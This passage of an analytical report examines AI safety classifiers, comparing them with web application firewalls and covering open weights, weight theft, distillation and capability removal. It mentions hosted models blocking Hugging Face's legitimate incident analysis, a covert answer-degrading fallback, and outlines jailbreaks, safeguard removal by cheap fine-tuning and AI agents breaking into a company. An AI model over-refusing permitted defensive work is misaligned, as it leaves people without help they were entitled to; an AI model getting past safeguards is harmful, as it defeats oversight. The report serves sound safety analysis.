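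*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected many of the critics' objections. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher who writes Interconnects, said he could no longer trust the model in his own field, and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier as it did for other restricted subjects. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the claim that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere.

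Anthropic announced the switch to a visible fallback on the evening of 10 June, the day after the launch, according to Understanding AI, and revised the system card the next day. Lambert welcomed the change but thought it didn't fully restore trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

Under the original policy, the public had a one-paragraph rule in a 319-page document and an estimate of how much traffic it would affect. Users had no record of the decisions, so they couldn't collect mistakes or check the claim that there would be very few. Even a narrow safeguard with a published rule can therefore be impossible to audit. The visible fallback gave users a record of the decisions, which answers Lambert's objection about trust fairly well. It doesn't answer Howard's objection to who could use the model, because an audit wouldn't change that.

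Honest users need to see when a classifier blocks a request so that they can report mistakes. Anthropic's argument for secrecy has some merit, because someone who sees every block can keep rewording a request until the blocks stop, but honest users far outnumber such people. The company seems to have accepted this, though it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible classifiers.

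### What outside testers could check

Government testers have had much more access than the public. In September 2025, Anthropic described what it had given CAISI and AISI while they tested classifiers for models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The table compares this with what the public has for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers.

| Part of the audit | Public, Fable 5 | CAISI and AISI, earlier models |
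|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Four categories with examples | Detailed content policy, including specific prohibited requests |
| Labelled examples | A description of how Anthropic made them | Not on Anthropic's list |
| Recorded decisions | Notices about a user's own blocked requests | Classifier scores during testing |
| Error rates | Anthropic's published figures | Their own tests of whether attacks succeeded |

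Anthropic also gave the agencies pre-release prototypes, documents on how the safeguards worked, and versions of the models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then see which safeguard stopped it. They could also compare an answer they had extracted with a helpful-only model's answer.

This access let the agencies check independently whether determined experts could get past the classifiers, and they found universal jailbreaks. Anthropic doesn't mention giving them ordinary users' blocked requests, which they would have needed to check the false positive rate in real use.

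For Fable 5, AISI received the final launch version of the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic quoted AISI's findings, including the jailbreak AISI developed within hours. CAISI's favourable verdict is known only from Anthropic's summary, so AISI's account is better evidence. When the government lifted its controls on the model, Anthropic promised its government partners earlier access to new models and their safeguards. It also promised to share the safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks so that officials can test them.

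Private testers supplied more evidence. Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which people attacked Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. By 5 June, about 100,000 attempts had produced two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, and none that was universal. A smaller private competition used Fable 5 itself and had no successes in 2,000 submissions. If every submission had the same independent chance of success, the 95% upper limit on that chance would be

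1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 0.15%

But attackers learn from their failures, so the assumption doesn't really hold. The participants also couldn't automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that used its own software, spent five days adapting an earlier method to the launch version of the safeguards and got the protected Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser.

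Researchers without special access have to rely mostly on what the company publishes. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, assesses how transparent and verifiable the documentation is but doesn't test the models.

Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid, since classifier scores would presumably help criminals find weaknesses, as they helped the government testers. But an outside reviewer could check for false positives by reading a random sample of blocked requests, under suitable privacy rules, and publishing the share that the written rule should have allowed. That figure would help an attacker very little, and programmers and biologists could use it to check a claim that they currently have to take on the company's word.

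## Web application firewalls as an earlier case of outside filtering

Website owners put filters around software they couldn't easily change long before AI developers did. A web application firewall sits between a website and its visitors, inspects each request, and blocks those that look like attacks, without changing the website's code. Some firewalls check the site's replies as well. This setup resembles a main model with input and output classifiers, and engineers have many years of experience with its drawbacks and failures.

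Suppose a shop's website inserts whatever a visitor types in its login form into a command for the customer database. Someone who types part of a database command instead of a name may be able to read or delete the records. Security engineers call this SQL injection, after the language many databases use. A firewall rule might block any form entry that contains the command for deleting a table, which keeps that attack from reaching the code but leaves the flaw in place.

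### Patching from outside

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free web security guidance, calls this virtual patching. OWASP's *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet* defines it as a layer that "prevents and reports the exploitation attempt of a known vulnerability".

OWASP prefers fixing the code, but the programmers may be busy, or the site may run another company's software that the owner can't edit. A virtual patch also needs less testing for side effects because it doesn't change the code. Updating a classifier has the same advantage over retraining the main model.

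The guide argues that halving the exposure in ten minutes is better than removing it completely in 48 hours. That argument depends on a repair following the quick patch. Suppose attacks arrive at a steady rate. Over the first 48 hours, the patch lets through about half of them, while waiting for the repair lets through all of them. But if the owner never repairs the code, the patch keeps letting half the attacks through, and after about 96 hours it has let through more than the slow repair did. An owner who applies the patch and then completes the repair at 48 hours lets through only about 24 hours' worth of attacks.

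OWASP also warns against patches that block only the exact attack reported. Anthropic's June patch for Fable 5 raised the same worry. In one OWASP example, a vulnerable page takes an identification number as input. A patch that bans the quotation mark used in the published attack is quick to write but fairly easy to get around. Rejecting everything except digits is much stronger, because an attacker can hardly write a database command using only digits.

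### Points, thresholds and strictness

Many firewalls use the OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS), a free collection of general rules, or base their own rules on it. As OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* explains, a rule that matches a request doesn't block it. It adds 5, 4, 3 or 2 points, depending on how serious the match is. The firewall then blocks the request if

sum of points ≥ threshold

The recommended threshold for requests is 5 points. A request that matches only a 2-point rule passes, but if it also matches a 5-point rule, it scores 7 and fails.

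The owner also chooses how many rules to run. OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* describes four levels of strictness, each adding rules to those of the level below. Level 1 should hardly ever cause a false alarm. Level 4 detects almost every attack but also flags a lot of legitimate traffic. The table gives invented scores for three requests.

| Request | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
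| Ordinary order | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Harmless question that quotes some code | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Disguised attack | 3 | 8 | 13 |

With a threshold of 5, the firewall passes both the question and the attack at level 1, and blocks both at level 2. Raising the threshold to 6 at level 2 would let the question through and still block the attack, but any attack that matched only a single 5-point rule would also get through. More than 50 rules cover SQL injection, so a real attempt can score 15 or 20, but only one rule may cover a rare kind of attack. OWASP CRS therefore advises owners to leave the threshold at 5 and write exclusions, which switch off a particular rule for a particular page or form field.

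AI developers can't correct a classifier's mistakes as precisely as operators can correct a firewall's. They can move the classifier's threshold or retrain it on new examples, but either change may also affect requests unrelated to the mistake.

Not all firewall providers follow the advice about thresholds. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, offers thresholds of 60, 40 and 25 for its version of the rules, with 40 as the default. It warns that even ordinary file uploads may exceed 25. If its rules add about as many points as the originals, a request has to match many rules before Cloudflare blocks it.

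### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free component that thousands of programs use to record their activity. A flaw in it, Log4Shell, let attackers run their own code on a computer by getting the right text into those records. The flaw became public on 9 December 2021, and Cloudflare saw the first attempt to exploit it nine minutes later (Graham-Cumming and Martinho, *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure*). The next day, Cloudflare (2021) offered its customers three firewall rules against the attack, and later set them to block by default.

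Log4j's maintainers released a corrected version that same day, so the firewall rules weren't much quicker to write than the repair, but they were much quicker to apply because a firewall provider could protect many sites with one rule. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US inquiry, describes organisations struggling to find out where they used Log4j, since it was often buried inside other software. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

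This part of the case for virtual patching doesn't carry over well to hosted AI models. The developer runs the main model on servers it controls or can update, so it doesn't have to search thousands of organisations for old copies. A classifier patch saves time mostly in training and testing.

OWASP CRS's *CRS and Log4j / Log4Shell / CVE-2021-44228* (2021) records how the Core Rule Set's developers repeatedly had to revise their defence against Log4Shell. An existing rule already caught the known attacks in ordinary form fields. But the team hadn't applied it to headers, the technical details that a browser sends with each request, because strict rules cause too many false alarms there. Attackers soon began using the headers. On 13 December the team published advice on extending the rule and proposed new ones. The next day it narrowed those proposals after reports of false alarms. On 15 December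 it added a simpler and broader rule, accepting that this might block some legitimate requests. By 23 December somebody had found a way past the new rule, although the older one still caught that attack.

Christian Folini, one of the project's leaders, wrote that the rules could "only buy you time" or stop simple attacks, and that updating the software came first. According to Security Affairs, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed installing a firewall among three immediate steps, but CISA's *Emergency Directive 22-02* calls a firewall an "important, but incomplete, solution" that attackers will be able to bypass. CISA still expected a firewall to reduce the number of alerts so that security staff could concentrate on the rest.

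The review board found less exploitation of Log4Shell than many experts had predicted, though it had no authoritative data on exploitation as a whole. Firewalls may have helped limit exploitation, but the updates also helped.

### Firewalls that only keep a log

A firewall in logging mode records the requests it would have blocked but lets them through. OWASP advises site owners to start each virtual patch this way so that they don't block normal visitors. HAProxy (2021), which makes software for directing web traffic, gave people new to its firewall the same advice during the Log4Shell emergency. Logging mode is sensible for a short trial, but the firewall stops no attacks in the meantime, and a busy owner may never switch blocking on.

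Cloudflare's *Always-on detections* (2026) attributes this delay to the extensive manual tuning that traditional firewalls typically need before they can block safely. Cloudflare had a reason to emphasise the problem, because it was announcing a product to solve it. But the developers of the free Core Rule Set describe much the same difficulty. They estimate that tuning the strictest level could take many weeks, and warn that an owner who skips this work may end up switching the rules off altogether. Reliable figures for how many firewalls stay in logging mode are hard to find.

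A legal or contractual requirement to have a firewall doesn't fully solve this. PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards, has required an automated defence of this kind for public web applications since March 2025. But it accepts one that only raises alerts, provided staff investigate them immediately.

The Core Rule Set offers a better way to test stricter rules. The owner can run rules from a higher level without counting their points, then correct the false alarms before letting them block anything. The existing rules keep blocking attacks in the meantime. Anthropic's shadow deployment in January 2026 worked in much the same way, but Fable 5's biology classifier started out blocking almost everything. Fable 5 had a fallback for this, while a shop could hardly do the same because it would turn away most of its customers.

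### Two readings of one request

Even a filter with excellent rules can fail if it interprets traffic differently from the system it protects. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, explained this problem for network intrusion detection systems, which inspect copies of network traffic and raise an alarm when they find a known attack. These systems have to predict how the receiving computer will interpret the traffic, but the traffic alone doesn't contain enough information for that.

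Suppose the monitor searches for the word ATTACK. If it accepts a stray letter that the receiving computer discards, it reads ATXTACK while the computer reads ATTACK, and no alarm sounds. If it discards a letter that the computer accepts, it reads ATTCK, and again no alarm sounds. Making the monitor stricter reduces errors of the first kind but can add errors of the second. The only full solution is for both to read the traffic the same way. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial systems and found all of them vulnerable to both kinds of error.

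Web firewalls still had this problem a quarter of a century later. Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025), in *WAFFLED*, sent 373,670 automatically generated requests through five well-known firewalls to small test websites. Each request contained a plain attack that the firewalls normally blocked. The team left the attack itself unchanged and altered only the structure around it. After removing duplicates, they had 1,207 distinct bypasses. (The abstract counts all five firewalls as bypassed, but a table in the paper marks Amazon's as not bypassed.)

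Dividing 1,207 by 373,670 wouldn't give a bypass rate, because the 1,207 excludes duplicates. Akhavani and colleagues also counted a bypass only if the website could still parse the attack. Without that condition, more than half of the altered requests might have counted, though most were harmless because no website could have parsed them. Tests of AI jailbreaks also need to check that the model can still interpret the altered request.

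The team's remedy was a program that checks each request against the formal standard for web traffic, then either rewrites it in a standard form or rejects it. The firewall and the website should then parse the request the same way. The program stopped all the bypasses in the study, though the team already knew about them. Firewall rules can also have flaws. In January 2026, OWASP CRS (2026) disclosed a critical flaw in a rule that checks how a request encodes its text, which had been present since the rule was introduced.

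A classifier can interpret a request differently from the main model even when the two are equally capable. The monitors that Ptacek and Newsham tested were no less capable than the computers behind them, but they followed different conventions. An AI classifier could fail in the same way if, for example, it received only the text of a message while the main model also received an attached image. Developers can prevent some of these failures by giving both exactly the same input. An activation probe goes further, because it uses the main model's own interpretation of the request.

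### How far the comparison with AI goes

Several organisations compare AI filters to web firewalls. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, uses the web firewall as a simple analogy for checking a model's inputs and outputs in *User/app/model firewalling/filtering*, part of its AI governance framework. Cloudflare describes its Firewall for AI as a web application firewall tailored to applications that use language models. According to Cloudflare's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, the product can sit in front of models from any company and apply the same policy to all of them. Cloudflare has an obvious commercial interest in the comparison, but the comparison fairly describes how the product fits into a system.

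Red Hat, a software company, is more sceptical of filtering. It argues that protecting a company's language models is more like classic security engineering than like filtering bad words. That engineering includes limiting what each part of a system may do and deciding which inputs to trust. Red Hat is concerned about prompt injection, in which the model mistakenly follows instructions contained in a web page or document. This is similar to SQL injection, because in both cases the system treats data as a command. But a programmer can reliably keep data and commands apart in database code, whereas a language model receives both as text.

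Red Hat's objection applies less to the misuse that safety classifiers mainly guard against, because that misuse involves no confusion between data and commands that could be repaired. When someone asks for help making a nerve agent, the main model interprets the request correctly, and the problem is that it can answer.

Experience with firewalls is a good guide to running a classifier. Developers should expect to patch quickly, spend a lot of time on false positives, and check that the filter and the model receive the same input. This experience is a poorer guide to what a classifier can achieve, for the reasons in the table.

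| | Web application firewall | AI safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What it keeps attackers from using | A flaw in the code that no customer needs | An ability that some customers legitimately need |
| Acceptable input | Often follows a formal rule, such as digits only | Almost anything a person might write |
| Rewording of a known attack | May need a new rule | Training may already have covered it |
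| Reason for a block | The log names the rules that matched | Usually a score and a category |

AI classifiers handle rewording better than firewalls do. A firewall rule usually looks for a pattern of characters, while a trained classifier can recognise a request in words it has never seen. Classifiers need this flexibility because ordinary language has no formal grammar that separates acceptable requests from dangerous ones. A chatbot can't accept only digits. A bank could limit its chatbot to questions about accounts, but a general assistant has to accept nearly any subject.

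The lack of a grammar also rules out the remedy that worked for Akhavani and colleagues. A developer could have a language model rewrite every request in plain words before the classifier and the main model read it. But no standard defines what the original request meant, so the rewriting model could misread a disguised request just as the classifier might, or drop a detail an honest user needed.

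The most important difference between web application firewalls and AI classifiers is what they guard. A database command in a login form is almost always an attack, whoever sends it, and fixing the code doesn't affect honest customers. Whether a request to write an exploit is harmful depends on who sends it, so even a classifier that interpreted every request correctly would sometimes block a legitimate user.

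OWASP tells website owners to check periodically whether they can remove their virtual patches because someone has fixed the code. An AI developer can't expect a similar fix if its customers need the dangerous ability, so its classifier has to keep working, and keep blocking some legitimate requests, for as long as the company offers the model.

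## Why classifiers protect only models with closed weights

A classifier can keep blocking requests only while the developer controls the computers that run the main model. A developer with closed weights has that control, because the weights stay on its own or its partners' servers. If the weights are open, anyone can download them and run the model elsewhere. The argument has two premises:

1. A classifier can block an answer only if the request passes through a system that runs the classifier.
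2. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the main model on a system that doesn't.

A classifier restricts only people who lack the weights or the means to run them, because whoever runs the model can leave the classifier out. This is true of activation probes as well as text classifiers, since both are extra software. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that outside filters can be very valuable to release alongside open models, but that users can trivially disable them.

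A developer that releases a model's weights also loses its other ways of responding to misuse, such as monitoring conversations, closing accounts and withdrawing the model. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't do the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

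The need for hardware gives some protection at first. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so most people would have to use it through a hosting company, which could add a classifier. But an attacker can choose the host. If p_i is the attacker's chance of getting harmful help from host i, their best chance among n hosts is

max(p_1, p_2, …, p_n)

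A good classifier at one host doesn't lower this figure if another host has none. The hardware barrier also falls fairly quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that models that fit on consumer graphics cards match the best models' performance within a year or less.

### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

In August 2022, Stability AI released the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion, along with a classifier that almost anyone could switch off. The company's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* says the classifier is "included by default" and that users can readily adjust its parameters.

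Boykis (2022) explains how the checker works. Once the main model has made an image, the checker converts the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. It then compares this embedding, a, with 17 fixed embeddings of sensitive concepts. For each concept b, it calculates

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. If the similarity to any concept is above a threshold, the user sees a black box instead of the image.

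The model generates the image before the checker examines it, so skipping the check doesn't make the image any worse. According to a post in *Lesson 9 official topic*, a discussion thread for a fast.ai course, a new version of the software for running the model had a simpler setting for disabling the checker. The post warns people not to use this setting in anything public, partly because they might breach the licence. That warning may influence a company, but a licence is hard to enforce against someone working privately.

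The same kind of checker is more useful on a hosted service. Replicate hosts other developers' models. According to its *Safety checking*, the company turns on the checker when people use its website to make images with two later models, SDXL and Flux, or with versions derived from them. Visitors can't remove the checker, although they could download the weights and run the models elsewhere.

Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The optional checker is only part of the explanation, since people also changed the models themselves. But no checker that users could remove would have prevented this misuse.

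Open guard models for text, such as Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, have the same limit. A company can use them to protect its customers, but someone who wants harmful answers can run the main model without them.

### Removing refusals by fine-tuning

Anyone who downloads a model's weights also gets the refusals it learned in safety training, but fine-tuning can remove those too, often cheaply. In April 2026, researchers from several institutions published an evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model. According to *Kimi K2.5*, a newsletter summary, one tester spent under $500 on compute and about ten hours reducing the model's refusals from 100% to 5%, and the model kept its core abilities. The 100% presumably refers to a set of requests that the original model always refused. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that the evaluation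 also found that Kimi K2.5 refused significantly fewer weapons-related requests than comparable closed models.

OpenAI got a similar result with its own open model, gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), its researchers trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its performance on tests such as the GPQA science questions.

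Only one person has to pay for the training that removes a model's refusals. If it costs $500 and 1,000 people download the result, that comes to 50 cents each. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them harder.

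For open models, safety training is still somewhat better than a classifier. It works by default, so it may deter someone who acts on impulse or doesn't know that modified versions exist. It does little against someone willing to spend an afternoon looking for one. Removing dangerous material from the training data may give longer-lasting protection, but it changes what the model knows rather than whether it refuses.

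### Stolen weights

A thief who copies closed weights gets the main model without its classifiers, so the case for relying on a classifier depends partly on keeping the weights secure. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) concerns models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic holds these models to both a deployment standard, which it meets largely with classifiers, and a security standard for protecting the weights.

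Suppose t is the chance that an attacker obtains the weights, and b is the chance that an attacker without them beats the classifiers. The chance of getting harmful help by either route is

t + (1 − t) × b

With invented values of 1% for t and 5% for b, this is about 6%. Improving the classifiers until b is 0.5% reduces it to about 1.5%. Even perfect classifiers would leave it at 1%, so beyond some point the developer gains more by protecting the weights.

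Anthropic considered two forms of theft. In the first, an attacker steals the weights for private use, which the company thought would be "very challenging for the vast majority of attackers", though presumably less so for a few, such as well-funded intelligence agencies. In the second, the thief makes an unprotected version widely available and somebody else uses it to develop a weapon. Anthropic thought this unlikely, partly because it expected to notice the version and act to shut it down.

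That reply is only partly convincing. Reputable websites would probably remove a stolen model quickly, so fewer people would find it. But as Casper and colleagues point out about open models, nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing copies they already have.

Theft would also do more lasting damage than most jailbreaks, because a stolen copy would remain usable without the classifiers. Anthropic could repair the classifiers after each jailbreak was discovered, so it expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

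Trained refusals would add little protection once a model's weights were stolen. Without them, as for some of Mythos 5's cybersecurity work, a thief could use the model's abilities immediately. But if removing refusals by fine-tuning costs hundreds of dollars, stronger refusals would hardly discourage someone capable of stealing the weights.

### Distillation

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. In distillation, the rival collects the model's answers and trains another model on them. The rival owns the new model's weights and can release them without a classifier.

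Anthropic said it added a distillation classifier to Fable 5 partly because it worried that others could copy Claude's abilities and release models nearly as capable without appropriate safeguards. It had already identified large-scale attempts to copy those abilities, the company said. When the classifier flags a request as part of such an attempt, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the copier's model learns from a weaker one.

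Distillation is hard to detect from one request, because a rival may mostly want good answers to harmless questions about mathematics and programming. The evidence is more likely to be in the number and pattern of requests, which may be spread over many accounts. If Anthropic misses the attempt, it can't take back the answers.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot on 22 July 2026 of secretly distilling Fable on a large scale, according to the trade publication Forkast. In February, Anthropic had attributed 3.4 million of 16 million suspicious exchanges to Moonshot. The Commerce Department is investigating, and these remain allegations. The timing gives some reason for caution about the claim that Fable's answers helped produce Kimi K3. People were already using K3 by 19 July, when the public had had access to Fable 5 for only about three weeks in total. That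 is little time to collect answers and train on them, though a developer could use them late in training.

A distilled model may not acquire every dangerous ability of the original. If Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers block an answer that contains an exploit, a rival can't train a model on that answer. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is much weaker than leading US models at exploiting software. This is plausible, but the rival can still train the copy further on hacking tasks, and ordinary programming ability will help it learn them.

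### How long closed weights delay access

Attackers who can't beat a classifier may only have to wait until an open model reaches the same ability. Researchers estimate this wait from the lag between open and closed models. As yaroslavvb (2026) explains in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, if an open model with score S comes out on date D, the lag is

lag = D − T

where T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least S.

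Epoch AI found that the most capable open models had lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points on an index that combines many tests, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For cybersecurity, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months for two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, one of which required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

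| Test | Open model | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI's short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| 32-step network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |

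It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's cybersecurity figure has fallen since it measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the overall lag had widened slightly since October 2025, when it was about three months. In October 2026, Epoch AI separately estimated a cybersecurity lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

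If a lag of four to seven months also applied to Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, an open model would match it between October 2026 and January 2027. This is a rough guide at best, since AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in ability it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

Even a delay of a few months can help. AISI calls it preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A software company might fix many flaws in four months, though its customers may take much longer to install the updates. The same delay would probably help less against biological weapons, because new vaccines and detection systems usually take longer to develop and distribute.

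By the time an open model catches up with the original closed model, the developer will probably have a better one, and the classifier can still restrict access to the new model's additional abilities. But the older abilities will be available without a filter, often at a lower price. AISI estimates that a long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

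### What an average lag can't show

An average lag can hide large differences between skills. If open models lag by three months on four skills and eight months on a fifth, the average is four months. The average is also four months if they lag by five months on the first four and have already caught up on the fifth. Anyone worried about the fifth skill needs to know which case applies.

AISI and CAISI tested whether Moonshot's Kimi K3 could exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to The Decoder, it set a record among open models but trailed leading US models by a wide margin and failed at the hardest levels. Its safeguards didn't block its attempts. Forkast reports that the assessment came out four days before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights.

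Open models can already do some other dangerous work. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users hadn't yet received them. Writing an exploit from a fix may be easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where the problem is. Firefox's developers already faced this risk, but they couldn't have learned that from a figure of six or seven months for cybersecurity as a whole.

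A lag also doesn't measure how far open models are behind today's best closed model. In yaroslavvb's data from June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But Fable 5 had already reached 60, and nobody could tell from the 3.4-month lag when an open model would reach that score.

Test results also depend on how researchers run the tests. Interconnects notes that Epoch AI's index and CAISI's comparisons use simple, standardised set-ups instead of the tools that models learned to use in training. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models, because it didn't try to get the best performance from them. It also says that its results support no conclusions about abilities outside cybersecurity, so they can't show when an open model will be able to help somebody make a biological weapon.

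### The case for releasing weights

Developers of open models can't rely on a filter, but they can test what a model would do without any safeguards and release it only if the result is acceptable. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a compute budget of perhaps several million dollars, who could modify the model but couldn't build one like it from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they removed the model's refusals, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

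The modified model did slightly better than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of four internal biology tests and worse on the other three. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the modified model didn't reach OpenAI's "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give beginners meaningful help to create known threats.

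OpenAI also asked whether the release would substantially advance what open models could do, and found that another open model already scored as well or nearly as well on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues hadn't given the other models the same extra training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

This is a better safety argument for an open model than pointing to a filter, because it remains valid when users remove everything they can. But the release is permanent, and attackers may later find better training methods than OpenAI had in 2025. Comparing each release only with existing open models also allows many small increases to accumulate. If each of ten releases added 3% to some dangerous ability, the total increase would be

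1.03^10 − 1 ≈ 34%

although no single release had changed much. OpenAI's fixed "High" level guards against this. A developer would have to repeat the test for every new model, and might well get a different answer for one as capable as GLM-5.2.

Open models can also help defenders when a hosted model's filters block their work. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models. The analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked it because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis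 that would normally have taken days.

The attackers turned out to be agents running on OpenAI's closed models, so keeping those weights private hadn't prevented the attack. Hugging Face nevertheless said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. But SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes David Sacks as saying there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. He also claimed that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on.

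It is much harder to establish whether open models help defenders more than attackers. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. The Firefox result supports the critic, since an attacker with an open model could use a fix to attack users before they received it.

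Developers of closed models could help by approving security teams for less restricted access before an attack happens. That would have prevented the blocked requests, but Hugging Face also wanted to keep the attackers' data and its own exposed credentials inside the company. It could do that by running a model on its own servers, whereas using a hosted model would have meant sending the material to another company.

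## Blocking access to dangerous capability or removing it

Anyone who runs an open model on their own servers can use all its capabilities, whether to analyse an attack or plan one. A classifier can't change that, because it only controls who gets an answer. Removal aims to make the main model unable to give that answer to anyone.

The two approaches lower different parts of the same product:

P(dangerous help) = P(request passes the safeguards) × P(answer is good enough to use | request passes)

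A classifier makes it less likely that somebody can reach a dangerous ability in a model, and removal makes it less likely that the model has the ability. If somebody gets around the classifier or switches it off, only removal still helps. But removal has to take away the ability without taking much else, and for some abilities nobody knows how to do that.

### How developers remove a capability

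A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. A developer can intervene before this stage by filtering the text:

1. Score every document for dangerous content.
2. Drop the documents that score above a threshold.
3. Add other text, so that the model still trains on the same amount.
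4. Pretrain the model from scratch on what remains.

Unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer collects "forget" text about the dangerous topic and "retain" text about everything else, then trains the model to do badly on the forget text while doing as well as before on the retain text. One method, MaxEnt, makes the model as uncertain as possible about the next token of forget text. Another, circuit breaking, trains small sets of added weights so that forget text produces activations at right angles to the original ones, which should disrupt the model's later computation.

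In localised removal, the developer reserves a small part of the network for the dangerous topic during pretraining, arranges the training so that text on that topic changes mainly the reserved part, and afterwards sets its weights to zero.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of filtering training data in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For the filter, a language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. The strong version of the filter dropped every training document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining set. A weaker version passed some of these documents to a small trained classifier, which could clear them for training. The classifier stage took less than 1% of the compute used to train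 the model.

The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, while random guessing should give 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a separate version, they scored each possible answer without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and the team found no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense or reading.

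The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the 24,453 documents, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this substantially, while developers' usual methods of removing knowledge after training fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no harmful material, also quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores.

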